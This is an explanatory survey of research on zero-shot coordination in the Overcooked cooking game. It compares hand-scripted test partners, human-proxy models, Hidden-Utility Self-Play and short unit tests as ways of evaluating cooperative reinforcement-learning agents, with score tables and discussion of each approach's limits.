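# Scripted Partners as a Test of Learned Cooperative Policies

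## How cooperative policies are trained and tested with strangers

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building an artificial agent that works well with a partner it has never met. Some researchers use the term only when the partner comes from an independent training run. The agent is usually a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in the current situation. Reinforcement learning produces a policy by repeating a task many times and making the actions that led to reward more probable. Researchers call the policy under test the *ego agent*, and they have to supply unfamiliar partners to test it with. One kind is the *scripted partner*, a hand-written program with a single fixed habit, such as carrying onions to a pot whatever the other player does. Researchers disagree about whether a score with such a partner is a fair measure of cooperative skill, and most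 of the evidence comes from one simulated kitchen.

### The kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the kitchen as a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks move about a grid. At every time step, each cook takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact" with the square in front, for example to take an onion from a dispenser or drop it in a pot. Three onions fill a pot. The soup then cooks for 20 time steps, after which a cook has to put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns a shared reward of 20 points. If both cooks head for the same square, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024), so they lose time when they get in each other's way. Carroll and colleagues scored games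 of 400 time steps, in which a score of 160 means the cooks delivered eight soups.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, put the number of papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked at more than 700. Most use some of the five original floor plans, or layouts. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, added two layouts with tomatoes, which give a partner more room for odd preferences.

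| Layout | What the kitchen is like |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared space where the cooks easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate areas with two pots between them; each cook can make soup alone, but one is nearer the onions and the other nearer the serving area |
| Coordination Ring | A small ring with the pots in one corner and everything else in the opposite one; the cooks must travel without blocking each other |
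| Forced Coordination | Onions and dishes on one side, pots and serving area on the other; neither cook can make soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | A larger ring around a long counter; passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them round |
| Distant Tomato | Onion soup and tomato soup both earn 20 points; tomatoes cook in half the time but need more walking, and a mixed soup earns nothing |
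| Many Orders | Three pots and three recipes; a high score requires use of the middle pot as well as the nearer ones |

The choice of layout affects what a test can detect. In *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing cooperative policies, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages layouts barely separate good training methods from poor ones.

### Self-play and its conventions

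The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode, and J(π, ρ) is the average return when a policy π plays with a partner ρ. In *self-play*, the policy trains to raise J(π, π) by practising with copies of itself, or with one partner that learns alongside it. The resulting policy often plays very well with its training partner but poorly with others, because it was not trained to raise its return with them.

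The trouble comes from *conventions*. A convention is one of several workable ways to share a task, and it works only if both sides follow it. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) give the example of two agents meeting head on, who can pass each other on either side as long as their choices match. Agents trained by self-play tend to settle on one convention, and their training doesn't reward being able to use the others.

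In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, Carroll and colleagues found that their self-play agents came to use only the top pot, while people use both. When paired with a person who had decided to fill the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for that person to deliver soup from the top one. Both plans were sensible, and the agent's had always worked with a copy of itself. *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Lupu, Cui and colleagues, 2021) describes the general mechanism, in which a self-play agent controls which situations arise in its own training, gets good at those, and falters when a new partner leads it into others.

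Self-play has produced agents that beat human experts at Go and Dota, but it fails here because a partner's unexpected move can hurt both players, whereas an opponent's mistake helps the agent. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but the opponent blunders and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent aims for a joint prize of 8 points, but the partner does something else and both end up with 1.

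Agents can do far worse with strangers than with the partners they trained with. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, tested this in a simple task outside the kitchen. Four agents start from the middle of a small grid and must end up on four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Ordinary self-play teams had an average return of 990, while teams that mixed agents from separate runs of the same training averaged 77. Agents trained by Kang and colleagues' own method still reached 957 in mixed teams, so the task itself doesn't explain the low score.

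In the 2019 study, Carroll and colleagues also tried a remedy. They recorded people playing together, about 16 games per layout, and trained models to imitate them by *behaviour cloning*, or learning to predict the human action from the situation. Models trained on half of the recordings served as training partners, and models trained on the other half served as *human proxies*, stand-ins for people in the test. Self-play agents did far worse with the proxies than with themselves, while agents that had trained with a human model did much better with the proxies than self-play agents did. The pattern was weaker with 60 real people. The agents trained with a human model did better than self-play agents in three of the five layouts and about as well in the other two.

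Carroll and colleagues raised another possible explanation for their result. Imitation models behave more randomly than a self-play copy, so the agent may have benefited mainly from encountering more varied situations, rather than from its partner's similarity to humans. They thought this unlikely, but acknowledged that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

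### Training against a pool

Two years later Strouse and colleagues showed that training with varied partners can help a great deal, even without human data. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), has two stages. First they trained 32 self-play agents separately, with different random starting weights, so that the agents could arrive at different conventions. They saved each agent before training, when it had reached half its final reward, and at the end, which gave 96 partners of very unequal skill. Then they froze this *training pool* and trained a new policy for the highest average return with partners drawn from it. Because the frozen partners cannot adjust, the new policy has to adapt to them. It can do so within a single episode because its network has a memory, so its next action can depend on what the partner has done so far.

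In the FCP paper's version of the game, which uses tomatoes and counts deliveries, FCP averaged 10.6 deliveries with a human proxy. The average fell to 4.7 when the training pool left out the two earlier snapshots of each partner, which suggests that training with less skilled partners matters a good deal. In games with 114 people, FCP scored higher than every other agent tested, including one trained with a model of human play, and the participants preferred FCP.

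Later methods mostly change how the pool is built. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEP, which adds a bonus for actions that are rare across the pool as a whole and, in the second stage, gives the new policy more practice with the partners it does worst with. Trajectory Diversity (TrajDiv), which Lupu and colleagues tested on the card game Hanabi, adds a term to the training objective that grows as the pool members' entire trajectories diverge. Yu and colleagues adapted TrajDiv to Overcooked and reimplemented FCP and MEP alongside it, each with a pool of 36, as baselines for their own Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which adds partners with odd preferences to the pool.

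A more varied pool does not guarantee a better ego agent. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the most behaviourally diverse Overcooked pool in their comparison led to worse coordination with new partners. Zhang and colleagues vary the kitchen as well as the partner. In tests with 73 people, their method outperformed FCP and MEP, even though only FCP and MEP had trained on the test layouts.

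### Who plays the stranger

Separately trained agents are the easiest strangers to obtain. *Cross-play* pairs the ego agent with a policy from another run of the same training method. A variant, which *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) calls inter-algorithm cross-play, takes the partner from a different method. Human proxies are harder to obtain because they need recordings of people, and they have quirks. Those of Carroll and colleagues sometimes kept repeating one action, such as walking into each other, until a hand-written rule made them do something random. Strouse and colleagues also used random agents, which are networks with untrained weights, to represent partners of very low skill. Much of this work ultimately aims at cooperation with people, but studies with people are expensive, and a researcher cannot rerun one every time the training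 code changes.

Unlike all of these, a script follows rules that someone wrote in advance. Yu and colleagues wrote one script that keeps putting onions in pots and another that keeps leaving onions on the counters. When a script can't do its usual action, for instance because every pot is full, it walks to a random empty square. Among the Overcooked studies that Wang and colleagues surveyed, nine used human proxies and only two used scripts. Wang and colleagues object that rules are laborious to write for complex environments, so they instead train partner policies that receive an extra reward or penalty for events such as picking up a dish.

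Recent work tests policies with more than one type of partner. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports kitchen tests with 12 trained partners of this kind, each in both starting positions. It also reports tests in a mining game with three official bots: a cooperator, a defector and one that mixes the two.

### What makes a partner unfamiliar

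Machine-learning researchers call an input *out-of-distribution* when it differs from the training data. Wang and colleagues apply the idea to partners. The training method determines which partners a policy is trained with, and these may differ from the partners it is paired with where it is used. A partner is out-of-distribution if its behaviour differs, by some measure, from the behaviour in the training pool, so the label has a definite meaning only when both the pool and the measure are specified.

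A partner may be strange to one ego agent and familiar to another, depending on the pool of partners each agent trained with. When Yu and colleagues ran FCP on Distant Tomato, every policy in the pool settled on onion soup. The pool therefore had no cook who fetches only tomatoes, and the FCP agent spoiled such a cook's soups by adding onions.

Whether a script counts as "unseen" depends on how the researcher chooses to compare behaviour, and more than one comparison is valid. For example, two cooks may take different routes across the kitchen and still put the same number of onions in the pots. Their behaviour is different if the researcher compares paths, but identical if the researcher compares *event counts*, meaning how often each of a list of events occurs in an episode.

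### What makes a test fair

Below, a test with a given partner counts as fair if it meets four conditions. This working definition does not come from the literature.

1. *A good score is possible with the partner.* Suppose that in Forced Coordination the cook on the ingredient side hands over nothing but dishes. No soup can ever reach the serving area, and the best ego agent in the world scores zero. Wang and colleagues guard against such cases by training a *best response* to each candidate partner, a policy meant to score as high as possible with that partner alone. They drop the candidate if the pair cannot complete a delivery.

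2. *A competent stranger could work out what to do.* The partner's conduct has to give enough away, early enough to be useful. A cook who has fetched tomatoes three times running has shown the habit. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card is playable. A newcomer who misses that code has not shown poor cooperative skill.

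3. *No method in the comparison was prepared for the partner's habit while others were not.* FCP beat its rivals by a wide margin with the untrained random agents of Strouse and colleagues. But a third of FCP's pool consisted of untrained agents of the same sort, and Strouse and colleagues themselves say its success there may not be surprising.

4. *The result bears on the claim.* A high score with an onion-carrying script shows that the ego agent can work around a cook who only carries onions. To conclude that it will work well with people, one needs some further reason to think that people resemble the script in the respect that matters, or that scores with scripts rise and fall with scores with people. The 2019 study is a warning on this point, since the advantage of training on human data shrank when real people replaced the proxies.

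## The case for partners with fixed habits

Yu and colleagues make the fullest argument for testing with scripts, starting from how training partners are produced. FCP, MEP and TrajDiv build their pools differently, but in all three, every partner learned by trying to raise the game's own score. The partners may follow different conventions, and the early snapshots play badly, but all of them pursue soup deliveries. Because the ego agent practises only with these partners, its training doesn't prepare it for one with a different goal.

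People often pursue something other than the goal of the task. Yu and colleagues cite research in economics and cognitive science that found people's choices can depart far from a goal even when the goal is clear. In a kitchen with two ingredients, a person who dislikes onions may fetch only tomatoes, though onion soup would score more. This preference differs from a lack of skill. A half-trained onion cook makes onion soup slowly, and practice with that cook doesn't teach the ego agent how to work with someone who fetches only tomatoes.

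The usual tests can miss this gap. Cross-play partners are normally trained on the game score too, so they seldom show the missing preferences. Yu and colleagues found that human proxies show only a narrow range of behavior, even though they imitate people. For each game, they measured one player's share of the onions put in pots and of the soups delivered. These shares varied widely across people's games, and the proxies' games covered only part of that range. The proxies that Carroll and colleagues released also work only in kitchens without tomatoes, where a partner has fewer preferences to show.

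With these proxies, HSP looks like a small improvement at best. In Asymmetric Advantages it beats the best baseline by 9 points in one starting position and 13 in the other, both less than the value of one soup. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit it scores about the same as MEP. The case for scripted partners is that a partner with one strong preference exposes a weakness that these scores don't show.

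The comparison of shares supports only part of this case. It shows that people vary more than the proxies do, but not that anyone plays as single-mindedly as a script. Scripts exaggerate a preference on purpose, because an ego agent may cope with a partner who merely prefers tomatoes but fail completely with one who touches nothing else.

### How Hidden-Utility Self-Play works

HSP adds partners with unusual preferences to the training pool. Yu and colleagues model such a partner as the player π_w in a *hidden-utility game*. π_w tries to maximize a hidden reward R_w that only it can see, while the other player, π_a, tries to maximize the ordinary task reward R_t. A solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies in which neither player can raise its return by changing its policy alone. If R_w rewards putting tomatoes in pots, then in equilibrium π_w puts in as many as it can given how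 π_a plays, and π_a earns as many soup points as it can given how π_w plays.

The method has five steps.

1. *Draw hidden rewards at random.* The set of all possible rewards is too large to search, so HSP considers only weighted sums of events: R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where each φ marks whether a listed event has just happened and each w is the number of points it is worth. The onion kitchens have six weights, each with two or three possible values. Placing an onion in a pot can be worth −10, 0 or 10 points, for example, and the game's own reward counts either fully or not at all. That makes 216 combinations. The list for Distant Tomato is longer, and some draws there even pay the partner for ruining a soup.

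2. *Train a pair for each draw.* HSP draws 36 hidden rewards. For each one, a policy with that hidden reward learns alongside a policy with the ordinary reward, and the first of the two becomes a candidate for the pool.

3. *Remove near-duplicates.* Different weights often lead to the same behaviour. HSP therefore records EC_k(i), the average number of times event k occurs when candidate i plays with its training partner. The diversity of a set S is the sum of c_k · |EC_k(i) − EC_k(j)| over all events k and all pairs i, j in S. Here c_k is one divided by the highest count of event k among the candidates, so frequent events do not swamp rare ones. Starting from a random candidate, HSP keeps adding the one that raises the diversity most, until it has 18.

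4. *Add partners who pursue the score.* The other 18 places go to the first, middle and last snapshots of six MEP policies.

5. *Train the ego agent.* It plays 100 million time steps with partners drawn at random from the pool of 36, and its aim is the game reward. As in FCP, its network has a memory.

Yu and colleagues tested the third and fourth steps by removing each in turn and evaluating the result with human proxies. In Counter Circuit, the full method scored about 107 in both starting positions. Without the filter, the pool grew to 54 partners but the scores fell to 80 and 89, so a larger pool full of duplicates did worse than a smaller one. Without the MEP partners, the scores were 94 and 100. In Asymmetric Advantages, removing either step made little difference.

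### Can a habit be irrational?

Yu and colleagues prove in Lemma 5.1 that, for any policy π that chooses its actions from the current state of the game, there is some hidden reward R_w for which the hidden-utility game has a Nash equilibrium with π_w = π. Every fixed habit is therefore the right way to play for somebody with a suitable goal. This bears on the objection that scripted partners are irrational because no sensible cook would do nothing but carry onions.

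The proof starts with a habit π and a best response to it under the task reward, π_a. Treating π_a as part of the kitchen leaves only one player, and Yu and colleagues look for a reward that makes π the best policy for that player. They use a version of the problem where players also earn a bonus, weighted by α, for acting unpredictably. The best policy in that version takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of action a in state s. The probabilities in π therefore determine the differences in Q between actions in each state, and one can solve for the reward from those differences. One number per state remains free, so each habit fits infinitely many hidden rewards.

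Without the bonus, the lemma is almost trivial. If the hidden reward is zero everywhere, all policies do equally well, so every policy is an equilibrium choice.

One can't dismiss a script by calling it irrational, because that can only mean the habit is bad for the game score, and Yu and colleagues dispute that people always play for the score. But the lemma also applies to a cook who stands in a corner all day or spoils every soup, so it gives no reason to think that a particular habit is common or that anyone could cooperate with it. Somebody who wants to use a script as a test still has to show both.

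Choosing test partners by how badly the ego agent does with them is also risky. *ROTATE* (2025), a paper on generating training partners, illustrates this with a small game in which the partner has two options. With the first, the team earns 5 points whatever the ego agent does. With the second, the team earns 1 point if the ego agent picks action A and nothing if it picks B. The ego agent can fall short of the best possible result only under the second option, so a search for the partner with the largest shortfall picks that option, even though any ego agent's team would score less with it. *ROTATE* therefore also rewards a partner for how much it can achieve with its best response. Wang and colleagues guard against sabotage by adding the game reward to every preference, whereas some of HSP's draws leave it out.

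Theorem 5.1 extends the lemma to training. Suppose people's policies follow some unknown distribution. For any margin ε > 0, there is a distribution over hidden rewards such that an ego agent trained to do as well as possible with the resulting partners falls at most ε short of the best average return possible with those people. Yu and colleagues prove this by rounding every policy to the nearest point on a fine grid of K probability levels, which leaves a finite number of policies. The lemma gives each of these a hidden reward, and each reward is assigned the total probability of the original policies that round to its policy. Rounding changes the returns only slightly, and the margin holds once K is at least 4|A|R_max / (ε(1 − γ)²), where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest possible reward and γ the discount factor.

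The theorem guarantees that a suitable distribution exists, but building it this way requires already knowing how people play. HSP's random draws are a guess at that distribution. Yu and colleagues defend the guess by arguing that preferences in this kitchen depend on a few kinds of event. That is plausible for onions and dishes, but only tests can show whether the guess is good enough.

### The scripts and the scores

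Yu and colleagues kept the scripts out of training and used them only as test partners.

| Script | Rule |
|---|---|
| Onion Placement, Tomato Placement | Always tries to put that ingredient in a pot |
| Onion (or Tomato) Placement and Delivery | Does the same half of the time, and tries to deliver soup the other half |
| Onion Everywhere, Dish Everywhere | Keeps putting onions or dishes on the counters |
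| Onion to Middle Counter | Keeps putting onions on random parts of the middle counter; for Counter Circuit only |

Another script, Delivery, brings ready soups to the serving area whenever it can, but the study gives no separate scores for it.

The scripts read the game state from the simulator. This gives them little advantage in Overcooked, because the ego agent also observes the whole kitchen, but it would matter more in a game with hidden information. When stuck, the scripts walk randomly, which makes them less predictable than their names suggest and may put them in the other cook's way. Yu and colleagues checked that the scripts differ from the partners in HSP's pool by comparing event counts.

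The next table gives the average score per game over five training runs and both starting positions.

| Kitchen | Script | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Onion Placement | 334.8 | 330.5 | 323.6 | 376.8 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Onion Placement and Delivery | 297.7 | 298.5 | 290.0 | 300.1 |
| Coordination Ring | Onion Everywhere | 109.1 | 124.0 | 116.9 | 121.2 |
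| Coordination Ring | Dish Everywhere | 94.4 | 100.2 | 107.3 | 115.4 |
| Counter Circuit | Onion Everywhere | 63.7 | 88.9 | 82.0 | 107.5 |
| Counter Circuit | Dish Everywhere | 57.0 | 53.0 | 57.2 | 78.5 |
| Distant Tomato | Tomato Placement | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato | Tomato Placement and Delivery | 177.9 | 180.4 | 164.8 | 234.6 |
| Many Orders | Tomato Placement | 282.6 | 225.8 | 259.2 | 317.8 |
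| Many Orders | Tomato Placement and Delivery | 329.1 | 328.1 | 295.7 | 324.5 |

HSP leads every baseline by more than 5 points in seven of the ten rows and is within 5 points of the best score in the other three. Its lead is only 8 points with Dish Everywhere in Coordination Ring, which is less than half a soup per game and about as large as the spread between training runs. Its lead is 255 points with Tomato Placement in Distant Tomato.

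That row is the best evidence for the argument. A score of 20 means one soup in 400 time steps, and HSP's agent delivers about fourteen soups in that time. The baseline agents add onions to the script's tomatoes, which makes a worthless soup that occupies the pot until someone takes it out with a dish. These agents do well in this kitchen when the partner sticks to onions, but they keep adding onions when the partner uses tomatoes. On their project page, Yu and colleagues show single games with this script in which FCP and MEP scored 0, TrajDiv 20 and HSP 300.

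The tomato cooks in HSP's pool may not be the only reason its agent did well in Distant Tomato. Yu and colleagues gave ego agents extra points during training for useful steps, a common technique called *reward shaping*. In Distant Tomato, an agent earned 10 points for fetching a tomato when a pot held only tomatoes and still had room, and lost 15 for putting a tomato into an empty pot. These bonuses and penalties shrank to zero by the end of training in the other kitchens, but only to half their original size in Distant Tomato. The rule was the same for every method, but FCP's agent had little chance to earn the tomato bonus because its trained partners all cooked onions. It is unclear how well HSP's agent would have done without the bonus.

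In the other tomato rows, the baselines' scores depend heavily on the script and the kitchen. When the script spends half its time on deliveries, they recover to between 165 and 180 points in the same kitchen. In Many Orders they score at least 226 even with the pure Tomato Placement script. A strong preference does the most damage where mismatches carry a heavy penalty, and the penalty is probably lighter in Many Orders because it accepts a soup of one onion and two tomatoes, so an onion in the wrong pot need not ruin the order.

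### A later test with scripts

Three years later, in *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with their own scripts, four for each of four cooperative games. In the kitchen game, the Fetch & Serve script only fetches dishes and delivers soup, and the Wait & Serve script waits at the pot for the soup and then serves it. With either script, the other player has to bring the onions. Agents trained with self-play or FCP pools scored zero with both scripts, and MEP's agent scored 2.

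The partner pools explain much of this. Teiletche and colleagues had 20 self-play policies play with copies of themselves and found that fetching onions and putting them in pots made up 80% of their task steps. An ego agent that practises with such partners rarely needs to carry an onion itself. FCP's early snapshots did not help, because they had the same habits and were only less skilled.

These baselines were weak, though. The ego agents trained for 4 million frames with pools of 4 to 12 partners, while those in the HSP study trained for 100 million time steps with pools of 36. The self-play pairs almost never served a soup. Longer training might have closed some of the gap.

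One result in the same test also counts against Yu and colleagues' argument. CoMeDi, a method that adds partners that score well when paired with themselves but badly with the rest of the pool, scored 141 with Fetch & Serve and 112 with Wait & Serve. Teiletche and colleagues' agent, trained with their own method, scored 53 with each. CoMeDi trains its partners only on the game reward, so they have no hidden preferences. A pool of partners trained to maximize the score can therefore cover a missing role, at least when something forces the partners to play differently from one another.

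Many recent tests still use partners with strong preferences but train them instead of writing them by hand. For instance, *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* uses ten held-out agents with randomly shaped rewards. This saves work, but HSP builds its own pool in a similar way, whereas a hand-written script comes from outside the training methods under comparison. That advantage is less clear in *PopGen*, where a language model writes the training partners as short programs, so the ego agent practises with scripts too. Teiletche and colleagues never gave the language model the test habits, but one style they mention from the generation step, an "onion-to-pot master", sounds much like one of the test scripts.

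Preparing an agent for unusual partners may also lower its performance in some kitchens. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tests agents with a held-out set of partners with strong preferences. In Forced Coordination, an agent trained simply to do well with a whole pool of partners beat two methods designed for a wide range of partners, including unhelpful ones. The paper suggests that preparing for such a wide range can hurt where both cooks must keep to precise roles. With the human proxies, however, HSP matched or came close to the best baseline in every kitchen.

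### A fixed habit can make an easy partner

A partner that does only one thing need not be hard to work with. In Asymmetric Advantages, every method scores higher with the Onion Placement script than with the human proxies, even though HSP's lead with this script is large, at about two soups per game.

| Method | Position 1, proxy | Position 1, script | Position 2, proxy | Position 2, script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
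| FCP | 282.8 | 304.0 | 203.8 | 365.7 |
| MEP | 291.7 | 295.0 | 203.4 | 365.9 |
| TrajDiv | 289.3 | 296.5 | 194.2 | 350.7 |
| HSP | 300.3 | 357.3 | 217.1 | 396.3 |

Most of the difference comes from the second position, where the baselines gain around 160 points. They gain 3 to 21 points in the first position, which is within the spread between training runs. The script keeps the pots full and never changes its behavior, so the ego agent can concentrate on dishes and deliveries. HSP's agent makes better use of this help, but the baseline agents are far from failing. This row measures how well an agent exploits a reliable helper, while the Tomato Placement row in Distant Tomato measures whether it can cooperate with a certain kind of partner at all.

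Scripts that clutter the counters give mixed results. In Coordination Ring, every method scores lower with them than with the proxies. In Counter Circuit, HSP's agent does as well with Onion Everywhere as with the proxies. It does better with Onion to Middle Counter, which repeatedly puts onions on that counter and so carries out half of the kitchen's fastest plan, scoring 149 and 147 points in the two positions, against about 107 with the proxies.

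Two scripts in *PopGen* show that a small change can turn an easy partner into a hard one. Both fill the pot with onions, but only Fill & Start also starts the pot, which a cook has to do in this version of the game. The five agents scored between 81 and 341 with Fill & Start and between 11 and 36 with Fill Only. (Teiletche and colleagues also reward the steps before a delivery, so these scores are not comparable with those of Yu and colleagues.) Their own agent served about eight soups per game with Fill & Start. With Fill Only, it averaged less than one pot start and less than one soup per game. A good score was surely possible with Fill Only too, because an ego agent would only need to press "interact" once more for each soup.

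## The case for short tests with a known right answer

An average score can hide a serious fault if the situation that exposes it is rare. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, raise this objection to any test that reports only an average, even a test with people. Suppose an agent freezes whenever someone leaves a plate on a certain counter, which happens in one game in 500. A study with 60 participants will probably miss the fault, and a single occurrence would barely change the average. Among a million users who play one game each, about 2,000 will encounter it.

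People may also change how they play once an agent is in wide use, so a study done beforehand can't sample the games the agent will face. Knott and colleagues tried to measure robustness with human partners in early experiments, but people differed so much that a clear result would have required a huge sample.

Software engineers have a similar problem, because a faulty program can give the right output for nearly every input. Their usual remedy is the *unit test*, which runs a piece of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the known right answer. Knott and colleagues apply this idea to cooperative agents. They put an agent in a specific situation, give it a limited time to act, and record whether it did the right thing.

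### Three kinds of test

The tests fall into three classes, depending on what the agent has to cope with.

- *Robustness to states.* The right response is roughly the same whoever the partner is. If the agent needs a dish and someone has left one on a counter, the agent should pick it up.
- *Robustness to partners.* The right response depends on the partner, but the agent doesn't need to remember earlier moves to find it. For example, a stubborn partner with a soup in hand insists on walking to the serving area, and the agent is in the way. The agent passes if it lets the partner through.
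- *Robustness to partners, with memory.* The agent can find the right response only by remembering what the partner has done. A partner who has stopped playing looks, at any one moment, like a partner who is about to move. The agent has to notice that nothing has happened for a while and deliver the soup itself.

The full suite covers ten types of situation, which the table condenses.

| Class | Situation | What counts as a pass |
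|---|---|---|
| States | A finished soup is on a counter | Deliver it |
| States | A dish or onion that the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| States | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it on a counter |
| States | The agent starts in an unlikely place, or the counters hold an unlikely number of objects | Keep playing as normal |
| Partners | The partner blocks the dispenser the agent needs | Take the object from a counter instead |
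| Partners | Both cooks hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put the object down |
| Partners | The agent is in the partner's path | Move aside |
| Partners, with memory | The partner stands still or acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

A situation qualifies only if what the agent should do would be obvious to a person with enough time to think. Knott and colleagues wrote several versions of each situation, with the cooks and objects in slightly different places, because a learned policy may pass in one version and fail in another for no good reason. They also looked for more weaknesses by watching trained agents play and by playing with them.

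That last step probably made the suite more thorough, but it complicates comparisons. If some situations are in the suite because learned agents handled them badly, learned agents will tend to score low on it.

### Why not search for the worst partner?

Knott and colleagues reject the idea of finding failures in cooperative games automatically by training a partner to minimize the ego agent's score. An adversary with full control of the other cook could block the delivery point for the whole game, so every ego agent would score zero. Limits on the adversary would prevent this, but an agent trained with such a partner may still be unprepared for real people.

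Agents do learn this kind of sabotage. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) used Cramped Room to test two methods, including CoMeDi, that reward policies for scoring badly with each other. The policies scored 220 and 240 in self-play but at most 2 when paired with each other, because they stood in front of the plate dispenser.

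Lauffer and colleagues propose that a fair adversary's policy must be a best response, under the game's own reward, to at least one possible partner. This is stricter than requiring the policy to be optimal for some hidden reward, which is true of any habit by a lemma of Yu and colleagues. An adversary trained under the stricter condition still cut a self-play agent's score from 240 to 4.6. The self-play agent relied on both cooks circling the kitchen clockwise, and the adversary went counterclockwise. That is a reasonable way to play, so the failure reveals a real weakness in the self-play agent.

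Taken literally, the condition allows sabotage. With a partner who blocks the serving area all game, every policy scores zero, so every policy is a best response. The training method probably avoids this because an adversary can't learn anything from such a partner.

### The scores from 2021

Knott and colleagues developed their method on the kitchens from the 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues, then designed four new kitchens in case the method suited only those. Bottleneck has a corridor wide enough for only one cook, and Room is a large open space. In Center Objects, the fastest route for carrying things runs through a narrow middle. In Center Pots, the cooks must go around the pots to reach everything else.

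They ran each test 50 times and used the share of passes as the score. For comparison, they computed a *validation reward*, the agent's average game score with 20 models of human players that it had not trained with. Ten were imitation models built from separate recordings. The other ten were hand-built planning agents, which list the tasks to be done, choose one and walk to it. The planning agents have adjustable settings for human traits such as pausing, making mistakes and giving way.

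No learned agent scored above 65%. These results are more than five years old, so they describe the training methods of that time. A planning agent with its settings at maximum ability scored 86% on the state tests, 95% on the partner tests and 75% on the memory tests. Knott and colleagues took these scores as a sign that the tests capture reasonable behaviour. But the same team built the planner and wrote the tests, so both may reflect the same ideas about good play.

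The 75% is odd, because the planner has no memory apart from a rule that makes it move at random when it gets stuck. Many of the memory tests may therefore not need memory. For example, a cook who always does the next useful task will take over from an idle partner without noticing that the partner is idle.

The human models are the clearest example of what an average can hide. Knott and colleagues tested the best imitation model for each kitchen, along with a planning agent fitted to human play.

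| Model | Validation reward | State tests | Partner tests | Memory tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 71.8 | 21% | 45% | 29% |
| Planner fitted to human play | 77.7 | 81% | 74% | 53% |

The planner and the imitation model differ by less than a third of a soup per game, yet the planner passes almost four times as many state tests. The imitation model's 21% pass rate also casts doubt on its use as a human proxy, at least in unusual situations, since people would surely do better.

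Reward and test scores also led to different conclusions about training methods. Knott and colleagues started training games from situations sampled from recorded human play. Test scores rose in nearly every comparison, while the validation reward stayed flat for agents trained with imitation models and fell for those trained with planners. A researcher who looked only at the reward would have dropped the technique. The higher test scores are consistent with *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), which later found that most coordination failures in Overcooked come from poor state coverage.

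Training with a pool of ten imitation models and ten planners raised the validation reward well above that of a pool of 20 imitation models, but the test scores were about the same. The validation partners were also half imitation models and half planners, so the higher reward may only reflect practice with similar partners. The increase also came entirely from Bottleneck. In other comparisons the two measures agreed. For example, replacing a single imitation model with a pool of 20 improved both.

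The disagreements show that the tests measure something the reward doesn't, but they don't show that passing the tests predicts success with people in rare situations. The study does not test this, and doing so would require the very large human samples that the tests were meant to avoid. Knott and colleagues also warn that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust, because no test suite covers every situation.

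### What a failed test locates

FCP's very low score with the Tomato Placement script shows that something is badly wrong, but someone has to watch the games to learn that the agent keeps adding onions. A short test could start with two tomatoes in the pot and an onion in the agent's hand, and the agent would pass if it kept the onion out of the pot.

Such a test would also classify the failure differently. In Distant Tomato, a mixed soup is worthless whoever the partner is, so keeping onions out of a pot of tomatoes is always right. The script therefore exposes, in part, a failure to handle a half-filled pot of tomatoes, although it appears to test whether an agent can adapt to a partner.

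A return also depends on how much the partner helps, as the high scores with the Onion Placement script in Asymmetric Advantages showed. A helpful partner is less likely to inflate the result of a pass-or-fail test of one specific action.

But a short test doesn't show how often the agent would get into the situation, or how much the fault would lower its score over a game. An agent that ignores a dish on the counter may just walk to the dispenser and lose a few steps, while one that never takes over from an idle partner may deliver nothing. Each counts as one failed test, whereas the score from a game of 400 time steps reflects how much each fault hurts performance, at least with that partner.

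### Later tests of the same kind

Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Coordination*, took the idea directly from Knott and colleagues and applied it to language models. They picked 66 situations by hand from four cooperative games, 25 of them from Overcooked, and wrote three multiple-choice questions about each, covering the state of the game, the partner's intentions and the best next action. The best model, from the GPT-4 generation, chose the right action less than 40% of the time. In Overcooked, scores on the state questions correlated strongly with scores in full games, and scores on the intention questions correlated only moderately, but the comparison included just four models.

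Writing tests by hand is slow, and Agashe and colleagues say this limits how far their benchmark can grow. In *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, Nikolaidis (2024) instead uses a computer to search simulated scenarios for varied and realistic failures. In one of his examples, a robot arm helps people cook without trouble in a user study, then moves to a home where the stove is far from the sink.

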